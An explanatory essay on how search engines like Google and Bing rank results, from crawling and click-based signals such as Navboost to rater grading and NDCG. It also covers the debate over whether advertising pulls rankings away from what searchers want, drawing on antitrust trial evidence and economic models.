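# Search engines and user goals: where ranking departs from what people want, and proposals to let users adjust it

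## How search engines order pages and what people use them for

A search engine is software that takes a query, the words a person types or speaks, and returns a results page of links to web pages that may help. Some links are organic results, which the ranking system places there without payment, and others are adverts. The page may also show a weather forecast, a map, a list of flights or, in recent years, a few paragraphs that a language model has written in reply. Almost any query matches far more pages than a person could read. Hearst notes in *User Interfaces for Search*, a textbook chapter on how people use search systems, that searchers tend to look only at the results near the top, which makes the order of the list nearly as important as its contents.

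Google handles most search traffic. It received about 89% of American queries in 2020, and Microsoft's Bing received roughly 6%, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2024), the ruling in an antitrust case that the federal government and nearly every state brought against Google. Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, the next largest, get their results from Bing. Much of what outsiders know about how Google orders pages comes from testimony and internal documents made public in the case. Most of that evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, so some details will have changed, but engines of this kind share the same general design.

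### One query, from crawl to results page

One of the example queries at the trial was "vacuum cleaner for a small apartment with pets". A search engine starts preparing for such a query long before anyone types it. A program called a crawler starts with a list of websites, copies their pages, and follows the links to other pages, where it does the same. Because pages change, the crawler keeps revisiting them, and it returns to popular sites such as the *New York Times* more often than to obscure ones. The engine stores the copies in an index, a database of the public web that it can search quickly. Even an excellent vacuum cleaner review cannot appear in the results if it isn't in the index.

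When the query arrives, the engine interprets it by correcting spelling, adding synonyms and grouping words that belong together. Here it also has to work out that the person wants a vacuum cleaner, not an apartment or a pet. Google uses language models for this. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, another Google system has learned from user data which words should be prominent on a page that fits the query, so a search for "1600 Pennsylvania Avenue" also favours pages about the White House.

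Retrieval then cuts the hundreds of billions of pages in the index down to tens of thousands. Google does part of this by matching words. It also has a system, RankEmbed, that turns the query and each page into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then picks the pages whose lists are closest to the query's. This could select a page about hoovers for cat owners in studio flats even if it shares hardly a word with the query. According to a U.S. Department of Justice exhibit, the method is extremely fast and good on common queries, but sometimes poor on rare ones.

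Several hundred of the retrieved pages then go forward to detailed scoring, and ten or so end up at the top. The score combines many signals, which are measurable clues about a page. Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, put their number in his testimony at "maybe over a hundred", as *How Google Search and ranking works, according to Google’s Pandu Nayak* relates. A Google engineer, in an account that the U.S. Department of Justice published, called three of them fundamental:

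- anchors, meaning the links from other pages to this one;
- body, the words on the page itself;
- clicks, historically a matter of how long a user stayed on the page before going back to the results.

Together these make up most of a base score for how well the page fits the query's topic. Clicks matter because Google watched how people reacted to documents instead of understanding the documents themselves, according to an internal presentation from the trial record (Google, 2023). The engineer added that, for most signals, Google fits a statistical model to page content, clicks and human raters' grades, so the judgement of paid raters also affects the ranking.

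A page also has a quality score, based partly on PageRank, the measure of importance on which Google's founders built their first engine. Each page divides its own PageRank equally among the pages it links to, so a link from a page that many others link to counts for more than a link from one that nobody links to. Hearst credits this kind of scoring, along with stricter matching of the query's words, with making a search for "Toyota" return the carmaker's home page instead of whichever page repeated the name most often. The claim that PageRank is part of the quality score today comes from Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals*, a trade-press reading of the trial documents.

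Google then reorders the list with a further set of functions, a step called re-ranking. Its engineers call these functions "twiddlers", and each one can raise, lower or remove a page for a particular reason. *Long List Of Google Twiddlers For Re-Ranking Search Results* (Schwartz, November 2026) reports that Olivier de Segonzac of the firm Resoneo had catalogued 120 of them. Some have self-explanatory names, such as "Spam demotions", "Freshness" and "SafeSearch", and a few appear to personalise results. The vacuum cleaner query probably involves "Deals", "Specialty merchants" and "Forums". The names don't show how far a twiddler can move a page or how often it acts, but the catalogue does show that the order on the screen reflects many purposes besides matching pages to the query, some of them legal or commercial.

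### What people want when they search

Information retrieval, the research field behind search engines, developed around collections such as library catalogues, and its researchers assumed that people search because they want information. Andrei Broder, who had worked at AltaVista, a leading search engine of the 1990s, argued in *A taxonomy of web search* (2002) that this was often wrong on the web. He sorted searches into three types by intent. In a navigational search, the person wants to reach a particular site, as with "american airlines home". In an informational search, the person wants something they expect to read on one or more pages; one of Broder's examples was "normocytic anemia". In a transactional search, the person wants to do something on the web, such as buy a product or download a file.

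To find out how common each type was, Broder surveyed randomly chosen AltaVista users with a pop-up questionnaire between June and November 2001 and got 3,190 usable answers. He also read 400 queries from the engine's log.

| Type of search | Survey | Query log |
|---|---|---|
| Navigational | 24.5% | 20% |
| Informational | about 39% | 48% |
| Transactional | about 36% | 30% |

Broder acknowledged that these numbers are uncertain. Only about a tenth of the users who saw the questionnaire answered, and they were not typical, since sexual queries made up about 12% of the log but under 1% of the survey. He could not find a simple question that separated informational from transactional searches, so he estimated the split from 200 responses. He called inferring intent from the log "at best an inexact science, but usually a wild guess". The trial figure for navigational queries was nearly 12%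 of Google's total, but it came from a different method and a different engine two decades later, so comparing it with Broder's figures doesn't establish a trend.

Broder's categories have held up better than his percentages. Google still uses a similar scheme with its raters, the people it pays through contractors to score search results. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for this work, describes queries in which the user wants to know something, do something, reach a website or visit a place in person.

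The manual also gives the example of "walmart". One person who types it may want the retailer's website, to order a kettle, another the nearest shop and its opening hours, and an investor this week's news about the company. The query can therefore be navigational, transactional or informational, and no single ordering puts the best result first for all three people. Knowing where the searcher is sometimes helps. Near Austin, Texas, "verbena" may mean a restaurant, while in Flint, Michigan, it means the plant. But location doesn't help distinguish the investor from the shopper.

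Longer queries would help more, but people have been slow to write them. Hearst cites studies of web logs in which the typical query had one to three words. In her example, someone needs connectors to join a half-inch gas grill hose to a three-eighths-inch outlet in the house, but types only "gas hoses" to see what comes back. That person will then adjust the query and try again, as 52% of users did in one log analysis. Hearst also reports evidence that many searchers would have preferred to describe their need in full but had learned that this did not work. These findings come from the keyword engines of the 2000s, which often handled full sentences badly. Her observation that people learn as they search does not depend on the technology. They sometimes start without a fully formed goal, and what they want can change after the first few results.

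### How engineers grade a ranking

Engineers who change the ranking need a way to tell whether the results got better. For this, Google relies mainly on about 16,000 human raters, according to its *Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2023), an overview for the public. A rater receives a query, a language and region, sometimes a more exact location, and a result to judge using two scales.

Raters use the Needs Met scale to judge how well a result answers the query. It runs from Fails to Meet through Slightly, Moderately and Highly Meets to Fully Meets. They may give the top grade only when nearly everyone who types the query wants one specific thing, such as the Amazon website for "amazon". Most queries, surely including the vacuum cleaner query, cannot have a Fully Meets result. Raters judge Page Quality, which runs from Lowest to Highest, without regard to the query. They consider what the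 page is for, how well it does that, and whether its maker has the experience, expertise and reputation to deserve trust.

A result can get different grades for quality and for meeting the user's need. Google gives the example of a result for "how many octaves on a guitar" that states the number of octaves on a piano and links to a page about pianos. The page gets a medium to high grade for quality, but the result fails to meet the need. If someone clearly asks for a certain website, that site fully meets the need even when its quality is very poor.

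Google instructs its raters to represent people in their region and to set aside personal opinions and preferences. Raters have no contact with the person who typed the query, so they have to infer the goal from the same few words the engine had. Their ratings are useful, but they are considered guesses about what most people would want rather than what that particular person wanted.

Google pools the ratings to measure its systems and uses them as examples for improving them. No single rating moves a page up or down. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) draws on Nayak's testimony to describe the pooled measure, a score from 0 to 100 called information satisfaction, which would fall by about half a point if all of Wikipedia were lost. Google also shows raters two lists of results side by side, one with a proposed change and one without. In 2023, it ran 124,942 of these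 comparisons, 719,326 other quality tests, and 16,871 experiments on live users, and made 4,781 changes to search.

Academic research on ranking mostly reports a different measure, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). It uses grades like those above and is higher when results with high grades come first. Suppose the vacuum cleaner query returns three results. The first is a thorough comparison of small machines, which a rater grades 3, the second is an advertisement for a pet-friendly flat, graded 0, and the third is a decent shop page, graded 2. Each result contributes its grade divided by a discount, log2(position + 1), which increases down the list.

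| Position | Grade | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.58 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

The sum, 4.00, is the discounted cumulative gain (DCG). The best possible order would put the shop page second, for a total of 3 + 2/1.58 + 0 = 4.26. Dividing the actual total by the ideal one gives a score of 4.00 / 4.26 = 0.94. If the flat had come first, the shop second and the comparison last, the score would have been 0.65, because errors at the top lower the score the most.

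NDCG measures only how well the order of results agrees with the raters' grades, so it can't detect when a rater has misjudged what the searcher wanted. If the rater assumed the searcher wanted to buy something, but the searcher wanted to know whether vacuuming frightens cats, a list full of shops could score a perfect 1.00. The grades also don't cover every aspect of quality that a search company might care about. A Google slide in the trial record ends with the remark "Capturing everything in a metric is tough!" after listing eighteen aspects of search quality, from freshness and topical diversity to privacy.

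### Four things that are easy to confuse

The person who typed the vacuum cleaner query might have a long-haired cat, thin walls and about $150, and want advice from somebody who has used the machines and does not sell them. All of this makes up her goal, but her query mentions only the flat and the pet, not the noise, the budget or the wish for an independent source. The engine cannot observe her goal, so it uses a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what one cares about but cannot measure directly. In search the usual proxy is relevance, meaning how well a page matches the query, as a rater judges it or as the engine estimates it from words, links and clicks. The ranking she sees follows this proxy, except where twiddlers and adverts have changed it.

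Errors can enter at each step from goal to query, from query to proxy, and from proxy to ranking. A searcher may leave what matters most to her out of the query. The engine may then settle on the most common reading of her words, or score a page highly because its owner has worked on the features the engine measures, a trade called search engine optimisation (SEO). Even if the engine estimates relevance well, some other purpose may change the final order. Doing a later step well does not correct an earlier error, so researchers who want to check the whole process need a stated goal, which is what searchers say they wanted when asked. Broder's questionnaire already asked people to describe in their own words the exact information they were after.

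People disagree about how far rankings depart from what searchers want, where the departure happens, and whether letting users adjust the ranking would reduce it. Four positions dominate the debate, and a person can consistently hold more than one. Many who build search systems hold that behaviour, interpreted properly, shows what users want, and that the remedy for a bad proxy is more and better data. Critics of the business model argue that advertising distorts the ranking, because an engine funded by adverts gains from some results that do little for the searcher. Others consider relevance too narrow a target, since a page can match the query perfectly and still have the wrong depth, date, source or reading level for the reader. Advocates of user control argue that searchers should be able to see the ranking criteria and set them, by blocking a site, changing a weight or writing an instruction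 in plain words.

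## The case for ranking by what users do

If someone asked the woman with the long-haired cat to list everything that makes a page about vacuum cleaners useful to her, she would probably mention the $150 and the thin walls. She might not mention that she distrusts reviews with no photographs of the machine, because she has never had to put that into words. But she will act on it when she searches, skipping one result, leaving another after five seconds and spending ten minutes on a third. These actions are behavioural signals. Many search engineers argue that such signals reflect criteria people could not list if asked, and that the choices of millions of people show what they want better than a questionnaire would.

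In slides from October 2017, a presenter at Google compared showing someone ten links to asking them which result is best. The titles and short extracts give the user something to judge by, and the click is the answer. The presenter said the bland results page, which people had mocked for years, had made Google's results great because it was so good for learning from users. Google learns less from other designs. One slide shows a box of facts about fleas with a button for more, and the presenter complained that users had too little information to decide whether to tap it.

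Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* reproduces slides that Eric Lehman, then a senior Google engineer, prepared for a staff meeting in December 2016. Lehman said that search works by induction, with each person benefiting from the reactions of earlier users and her own reactions helping the next person. He concluded that Google had to design pages that let it learn from users as well as serve them. If he is right, the cat owner doesn't need to explain what she wants, because earlier cat owners have already shown which reviews are worth reading.

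### From clicks to a ranking signal

Google logs which results a person opens, whether and how quickly she goes back to the results page, how long she hovers over a result and how she scrolls, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in its 2024 ruling. In September 2025 the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued a second opinion, on remedies for Google's illegal monopoly, which describes these records in more detail. They go into a system named Glue, essentially a "super query log". For each search it holds:

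- the text of the query, its language, and the user's location and type of device;
- what the results page contained, including the ten links and any images, maps or boxes of facts;
- what the user did there, such as clicking, hovering or staying on the page;
- how Google interpreted the query, including any spelling correction.

Navboost, one of Google's most important ranking signals, comes from the part of this log that covers ordinary web links. Despite the name, it is a simple thing. "It's just a big table," Lehman testified, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* (2025). The table records how many clicks each page received after each query. Google splits the counts by location and device, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), a set of notes taken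 for the remedies trial. If the split were as fine as a single city, the entries for "verbena" might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Page | Clicks in Austin | Clicks in Flint |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant's website | 900 | 10 |
| Gardening guide to verbena | 60 | 400 |

Nobody had to tell Google that Austin has a restaurant by that name. The table can also work in reverse, from a page to the queries that led people to it. If people open the same review after searching for "quiet hoover" and "best vacuum for cat hair", that is a clue to what the review is good for, even if its author used neither phrase.

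Google fills Navboost with 13 months of queries and clicks from users around the world, down from 18 months before 2017. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Bing would need more than 17 years to collect as much data as Google does in those 13 months. Google also receives a wider range of queries. In a week's sample of 3.7 million different phrases that people had typed into either engine, 93% appeared only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. This range matters a great deal for a system that relies on stored clicks, since it has no record of how people reacted to results for a query it has never received.

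Google's *Logging & Ranking* (2023), a set of slides from May 2020 that became public at the trial, explains how engineers infer from clicks whether a page is good. They start with a small amount of data in which they already know that one result is good, another bad, or one better than another. They look at what users did with those results, then search for the same patterns in the rest of the log. The patterns can be counterintuitive. If someone clicks on three results, the presenter explained, probably all three are bad, because people with an easy query don't need three. Engineers then have to work out which was the most promising. People at Google had worked on interpreting clicks for more than 15 years, but the presenter still described the output as statistical correlations, "nothing really reliable". Engineers also have to correct for a link's position, since people click more on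 whatever is already at the top.

The small set of known answers comes largely from human raters. According to a slide that an expert for the government showed at the liability trial, Google sets the parameters of Navboost's functions by trying to maximise the information satisfaction score, which pools raters' grades. Roughly speaking, if a long visit counts for more than a quick one, that is because this weighting produces rankings that raters like. So Google does not simply put the most-clicked page first. Nayak said on the January 2025 call that Google avoids merely predicting clicks, because they are easy to manipulate and a poor proxy for a better experience.

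This makes the engineers' position easier to defend than their slides suggest, but it also means that the ranking doesn't rely purely on what users do. The click records extend the raters' guesses to billions of searches that no rater will ever see. If raters consistently misread a kind of query, more clicks would not necessarily correct the mistake.

### What language models added

Memorising clicks works best for common queries. Rare ones make up about a third of Google's traffic and 90% of its distinct queries, according to a Google document that the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia cited in 2025. The cat owner's query may well be rare. Google has developed models for such queries, including RankBrain, DeepRank and RankEmbed, which generalise from queries it has data on to queries it does not. If people who searched for "hoover for studio flat with dog" liked a certain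 page, a model that detects the similarity can suggest it to her too.

Newer ranking models need about a billion records of user behaviour, while older signals used up to a trillion. Google trains RankEmbed on part of 70 days of search logs, together with raters' scores. It uses a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and gives better results. MUM, a later language model, learned mostly from the text of web pages, plus some click data.

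Google's language models have not replaced Navboost. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google adds their scores to the older signals and balances one against another. Navboost still beats language models at some things, such as keeping results fresh. Google also likes signals that its engineers can inspect. HJ Kim, who spent years developing Navboost, explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025) that Google builds most signals by hand so that it knows what to fix when something breaks. But the balance may be changing, as Nayak said in January 2025 that Google was rethinking its search system from the ground up, with language models in a more prominent role.

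Google's rivals consider its click records valuable. The founder of DuckDuckGo testified that access to them would probably speed up the company's work on its own index by years. In its 2025 opinion, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google to share the data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but not the models themselves. Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reports that Google appealed against the monopoly ruling in January 2026. In May, the judge refused to suspend the data-sharing order during the appeal, according to Hoodline's *D.C. Judge Keeps Heat on Google Over Search Data Sharing* (2026). Each extra record adds less than the one before, but the court found no clear point at which more data stops being useful.

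### The bug that improved Bing's numbers

Engineers also use behaviour to judge changes to the engine, since they have reason to doubt their own judgement. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, reported that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft, where they worked, had improved the targeted measures. So companies run controlled experiments, in which they divide users at random into two groups, give one group the changed version, and compare what the groups do. An experiment can settle, for example, whether a search for "mahjong" should put Wikipedia first or a site where people can play the game, provided everyone agrees beforehand on the measure that decides it.

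Choosing that measure was hard because numbers that track a search engine's business goals can rise when its results get worse. Microsoft's executives had two main long-term goals for Bing, a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search. When a bug in one experiment caused Bing to show users very poor results, distinct queries per user went up by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%.

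People who did not find what they wanted had to search again, which raised the number of queries. They also clicked on more adverts, because the adverts looked relevant compared with the bad results around them. Kohavi and colleagues liken this to a shop that raises its prices and takes more money at first, but loses customers over time.

To find a better measure, they broke the monthly number of queries into three parts:

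distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity on the search engine. "Distinct" means that a query someone repeats within half an hour counts once. The formula separates numbers that should rise from numbers that should fall.

The number of users can't be used to judge an experiment, because the experimenters decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session should generally fall when results improve, since people who find things quickly don't need to keep rephrasing. But the number can also fall because people give up. If the cat owner types one query and stops, she may have found an excellent review or gone to ask her sister. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want fewer queries per session only if users complete their tasks, which is difficult to observe.

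That leaves sessions per user, which they made a key part of Bing's criterion for judging experiments. They reason that satisfied users come back more often. Revenue can remain a goal, as long as a change that raises it does not make people return less often.

An example with invented numbers shows how the total can mislead:

| | Users | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Total queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
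| Normal results | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 2,000 |
| Worse results | 100 | 9.5 | 2.3 | 2,185 |

Total queries rise by about 9%, even though people come back 5% less often. At 2.3 queries per session, the total would fall below the original 2,000 if sessions per user dropped below about 8.7, or if nine of the hundred users left for good (91 × 9.5 × 2.3 ≈ 1,988). An experiment that ends after a few weeks could easily miss such a fall, but the problem would show up earlier in sessions per user.

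Kohavi and colleagues give no figure for sessions per user in their account of the bug, so the 5% fall here only illustrates their reasoning. The bug does show that queries and revenue can rise when results get much worse. Defenders of behavioural data can reasonably say this supports their case, because the mistake was to count the wrong behaviour and they have a better one to offer.

### Who leaves, and why people come back

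The better measure works only if dissatisfied users leave, or at least search less. Kohavi and colleagues openly assume that a better experience will eventually bring in more users, an assumption their experiments could not test. Two witnesses at the remedies trial agreed. One from Google said that users had returned every time the company worked on quality, and one from Microsoft said that the quality of the experience essentially drives retention. Both know the business well, but they work for companies that would like this to be true.

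Users are more likely to leave a search engine when they have a better alternative. Bing's users in 2012 could easily switch to a much larger rival, so sessions per user was probably a sensitive indicator of problems for Microsoft. Google's users have fewer alternatives, and many people stay with whichever engine their device came with. When Google deliberately worsened its results in a 2020 study, its search revenue hardly fell. Users also have to notice a problem before they will leave because of it. If the cat owner reads a persuasive review and buys a machine that turns out to be deafening, she may blame the manufacturer or herself and keep using the same search engine.

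The measure also assumes that people who return were well served. Many return out of habit, but in a controlled experiment habit affects both groups alike, so it is more likely to hide a difference between them than to create one. Unfinished searches are a harder problem. Someone who gives up and tries again an hour later starts a second session, which Bing's measure counts in the engine's favour. The cat owner adds one session to the total if she finds the right vacuum cleaner on Monday evening, but five if the reviews are so poor that she has to come back every evening until Friday. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but had no good way to tell where one task ended and another began.

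## The case that advertising pulls ranking away from users

The bug at Bing made money by accident, but critics think an engine funded by adverts always has a reason to tolerate such results. Google's founders made this argument as doctoral students at Stanford, before they had a company. *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (Brin and Page, 1998) describes their prototype and has an appendix titled "Advertising and Mixed Motives".

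Brin and Page gave the example of a search for "cellular phone" on their Google prototype. The first result was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, which had a high PageRank. They wrote that an engine that sold adverts to phone companies would struggle to justify that result to those companies. They expected engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

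The bias Brin and Page feared could be much subtler than selling the top place, which an engine called OpenText reportedly did until there was an uproar. An engine could slightly raise the scores of friendly companies and slightly lower those of competitors, and outsiders would struggle to detect it. It could also leave a fault unfixed. Brin and Page noticed that a major engine did not return a large airline's home page when people searched for the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advert for that query, which a better engine would have made unnecessary.

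Brin and Page conceded that some advertising would survive even perfect results, since companies will always pay to win customers from a rival or to announce something new. But they wanted at least one competitive engine to be transparent and stay in the academic world. Google was selling adverts within about two years. The appendix to their 1998 paper is a prediction supported by a few anecdotes about other people's engines, so it is no evidence of what Google did later, but its economic argument has lasted.

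### How a good result can cost money

Suppose the cat owner searches for a quiet vacuum cleaner. Manufacturers pay the engine each time someone clicks on their adverts, but it earns nothing from clicks on organic results. If the first organic result is an excellent independent review, she may open it and never look at the adverts. If the organic results are mediocre, she is more likely to click on an advert, as users were during Bing's bug, so the engine earns more from giving her worse results.

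An engine that shows worse results may also lose the user's next search. Its income is the number of searches multiplied by the earnings per search, and worse results reduce the number of searches while raising the earnings from each. With invented numbers, suppose 100 searches bring in $5 from adverts when the results are good and $8 when they are worse. If the worse results drive away a fraction L of all searches, the engine earns 8 × (1 − L) dollars where it used to earn 5. It breaks even when L = 1 − 5/8 = 0.375, so worse results raise its income unless it loses at least 37.5% of its searches. By the same calculation, a 30% rise in revenue per user, like the one from Bing's bug, would increase total revenue until about 23% of users had left.

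Few people at a search company would propose anything so drastic. A more likely change raises revenue from $5.00 to $5.10, and that gain disappears if searches fall by about 2%. This leaves much less room for lost searches, but a drop that small is also much harder to notice.

The extra money also arrives sooner than the losses. Suppose the $8 results drive away 5% of the remaining searches every month. Monthly revenue doesn't drop below $5 until the eleventh month, and for 21 months total revenue since the change stays higher than it would have been without it. A manager with quarterly targets would go seven quarters before the decision had cost the company money overall.

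The argument applies only where adverts and organic results compete for the same click. Few companies are likely to want to advertise to someone asking how many octaves a guitar has, so the engine has little to gain from giving a bad answer. If advertising distorts ranking, the effect should be greatest for commercial queries like the cat owner's.

### A model of diverted search

Economists have studied the same temptation in other businesses. Supermarkets put milk at the back of the shop, and fashion magazines hide the table of contents among pages of adverts. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, built a model to explain when a business that helps people find things will deliberately make their search longer.

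In their basic model, a single intermediary gives people access to two stores. Each person would get a large benefit H from her favourite store and a smaller benefit L from the other, but she can't tell which is which until she has visited one. The intermediary can tell, and it directs her to her favourite first with probability q. Each visit takes effort c, which varies from person to person. The intermediary earns a fixed amount per visit, which may differ between the stores. People know q when they decide whether to use the intermediary.

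Anyone whose effort costs less than L visits both stores anyway. The intermediary's choice matters for people with costs between L and H. With probability q, such a person finds her favourite immediately, gains H − c and stops. Otherwise she visits the other store, then continues to her favourite, and gains H + L − 2c. On average she gains

H + (1 − q)L − (2 − q)c

and if this is negative she stays away. A lower q therefore brings more visits to the store people like less, but fewer people.

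In an example with 100 people, the cost of visiting a store is spread evenly between nothing and $1. A visit is worth 70 cents at a person's favourite store (H) and 10 cents at the other (L). If the intermediary sends everyone to their favourite first (q = 1), 70 people come, and 10 of them visit both stores. If it sends half of them to the other store first (q = 1/2), everyone with a cost above 50 cents stays away. The 50 who still come all reach their favourite, but 30 also visit the other store: the 10 who would have gone anyway and half of the remaining 40. Whether misdirecting people is profitable depends on what the intermediary earns from each kind of visit.

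| Earnings per visit | Perfect directions | Half misdirected |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite $2, other $1 | $150 | $130 |
| Favourite $1, other $1 | $80 | $80 |
| Favourite $0, other $1 | $10 | $30 |

Hagiu and Jullien's main result gives the general condition. An intermediary with perfect directions gains by misdirecting a few people if

r(other) × [F(H) − F(L)] > r(favourite) × (H − L) × f(H)

Here r is the average revenue per visit, F(H) − F(L) is the share of people with costs between L and H, and f(H) measures how many people have costs close to H. The left side is the extra revenue from people who keep visiting. The right side is the revenue lost from people who were only just willing to visit and now stop. When costs are spread evenly, as in the example, the condition becomes r(other) > r(favourite).

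A search engine resembles the case in the last row of the table. A later paper, *Search Diversion and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013), lists search engines among the platforms that earn nothing from the content people came for, which here is the organic results. The right side of the condition is then zero, so some diversion is always profitable.

But a search engine can divert users in this sense without changing its organic ranking. Hagiu and Jullien called search engines arguably the least biased of online intermediaries, and the diversion they had in mind at Google came from the adverts around the organic results. The eleventh organic result may suit a searcher better than an advert on the first page, but she has to go to the second page to find it. The model can explain why an engine places adverts where people will see them first, but it gives much weaker grounds for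 thinking that the engine also worsens the organic results.

The assumption that people know q is also doubtful for search. Hagiu and Jullien point out that the intermediary benefits from publicly committing to q. If people could not observe q, the intermediary would be tempted to misdirect more of them than it had promised. They would expect this, and its directions could then be no better than a coin toss. A shopper soon learns that the milk is at the back, but the cat owner doesn't know which reviews a better engine would have found. Brin and Page thought that even experts had great difficulty evaluating search engines. Searchers may rely on reputation, which probably restrains an engine less than direct knowledge would.

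More competition would not necessarily reduce diversion. In the 2013 paper, a rival reduces it when the two platforms are close substitutes. When they are moderately different, both can divert users more than a monopolist would, perhaps because users are harder to attract and each platform tries to earn more from those it has. Charging users a fee more reliably weakens the incentive to divert them, since the platform then earns something from giving them what they came for.

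### Evidence from Google

A model can show that an incentive exists, but not whether anyone acts on it. Emails from the American antitrust case show that people at Google argued about whether to act on such an incentive in 2019, when search revenue was falling short of the company's plan.

On 5 February 2019, Jerry Dischler, an executive in Google's advertising division, declared a "code yellow", the company's term for a problem that needs urgent attention (Fisher and Dischler, *search revenue code yellow*, 2019). He gave three reasons: people were making fewer searches than forecast, especially on desktop computers; changes meant to raise revenue were slightly behind the previous year's schedule; and some advertisers and industries were spending less. He asked the search team and the team behind Chrome, Google's browser, to find out why searches were below forecast. He also asked recipients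 not to share the message, because Google prided itself on not making its teams worry about revenue.

The leaders of search were already unhappy. In *Getting ridiculous*, Gomes, Fox and Thakur (2019) discussed requests from finance and advertising for more users and a company goal of 2% more commercial queries that year. Ben Gomes headed search, Nick Fox ran its product side, and Shashi Thakur led much of its engineering. Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. If each visit is efficient, people look at fewer products per visit, but over time they come more often and buy more. Better search could likewise mean fewer queries at first. He concluded that his team could not fine-tune the number of queries without giving up on making searches efficient, and wrote that "there was a good reason our founders separated search from ads."

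Fox explained the advertising team's view by analogy to a factory, where that team set the price of the widgets and the search team was responsible for the quantity. The advertising team felt that search was not doing enough about quantity. Fox thought search had the right approach, and remarked that the advertising team's methods produced "2.5 screens of ads on mobile queries" as well as strong revenue growth. Gomes agreed with Thakur that search was "getting too close to the money". He was willing to help investigate a loss of queries but not a loss of revenue.

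According to The Star's *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads* (2023), the code yellow lasted seven weeks, during which Google reassigned engineers from search and Chrome to work out why queries had slowed. In March Prabhakar Raghavan, who then worked on the advertising side and later succeeded Gomes, wrote that "heroic RPM engineering" had rescued revenue (RPM is revenue per thousand searches). He added that queries were still weak and that the year's plan would need "drastic steps on the query side". Gomes drafted an angry reply, which lawyers read out at the trial. He wrote that Google could increase queries "quite easily in the short term in user-negative ...", and warned that using the number of queries to decide which changes to launch would have a subtly bad effect even on a company determined not to do such things.

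Gomes testified in court in October 2023 that the quarrel was about how to measure growth (The Capitol Forum, *USA v Google*, 2023). He said he had written the draft in annoyance and did not believe he had sent it. As an example of a change that would be bad for users, he gave turning off spelling correction, which he said Google would never do. He also said that advertisers cannot buy a better place in the organic results and that both divisions wanted to keep users for the long run.

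The two sides eventually agreed to count "semantic user needs" instead of queries. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" makes two queries but has one need. Counting needs removes the most obvious reward for making people rephrase their searches. But Google groups queries only within a single visit, so repeated visits for the same unfinished search would probably still raise the count, just as they raise sessions per user.

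Another thread from that spring is harder to describe as a dispute about measurement. Chrome had changed its address bar seven months earlier, which had reduced the number of searches people made. Anil Sabharwal of the Chrome team wrote on 30 April that everyone agreed undoing the change would be worse for users. Some people in an experiment that removed it had thought its absence was a bug. He proposed increasing queries in other ways that he considered good for users. On 3 May, in *Important SQV Update*, Dischler (2019) asked his colleagues to reconsider undoing the change anyway, because revenue was behind plan and the sales team was about to miss its quota for a second quarter. "How badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" he asked. He said the search team was also helping to bring forward a new mobile layout that would raise revenue. The thread ends without a decision on the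 address bar.

*In Response To Google*, from Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, reproduces a statement in which Google maintained that the organic results "are not affected by our ads systems". Zitron replied that this misses the point, because the emails show that the search division had to do what advertising and finance asked. Pixel Envy's *Google Revenue Emergency Blurred Line Between Search, Ads* (2023), a blogger's reading of the evidence, is more cautious. It cites an April 2019 Google slide that describes a "strong separation" between the search and ads teams but also shows them working together to win back commercial searches, which is not necessarily sinister.

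Both Google's statement and Zitron's reply can be true. The emails show that the advertising division pressed the search and browser teams for more queries, and that executives seriously discussed a step they knew to be bad for users. But they contain no instruction to move an organic result up or down to benefit an advertiser. A target for queries can harm a search engine even if nobody tampers with the ranking, because engineers may pass over an improvement that would save people a second search.

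Regulators have found clearer evidence of commercial interest in the ranking itself. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison shopping service, a practice known as self-preferencing. Google placed its own service at or near the top of the results, while its algorithms demoted rivals. Even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in September 2024. Google's motive was to promote another of its own businesses, which is not quite the same as selling more adverts. The case also concerned harm to competition, not whether searchers found what they wanted.

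### When revenue can rise without hurting users

A search engine that earns money from adverts can still raise its income without giving people worse results. Kohavi and colleagues describe an example from Bing in a later book. In 2012 an employee suggested lengthening the titles of adverts by adding the first line of the text below. Nobody expected much from the idea, so it waited more than six months before a developer tried it on some of Bing's users. Within hours an alarm went off because revenue looked too high to be real. The change had in fact raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, without significant harm to the key measures of users' experience. Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period to check the result.

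Bing was running over 10,000 experiments a year, and a simple feature brought an improvement this large only once every few years. Still, the example shows that raising revenue per search does not always make search worse for users. The old titles may have told people too little about what the advertiser was selling, and a person who wants to buy a vacuum cleaner today may be happy with an advert from a shop that has one in stock.

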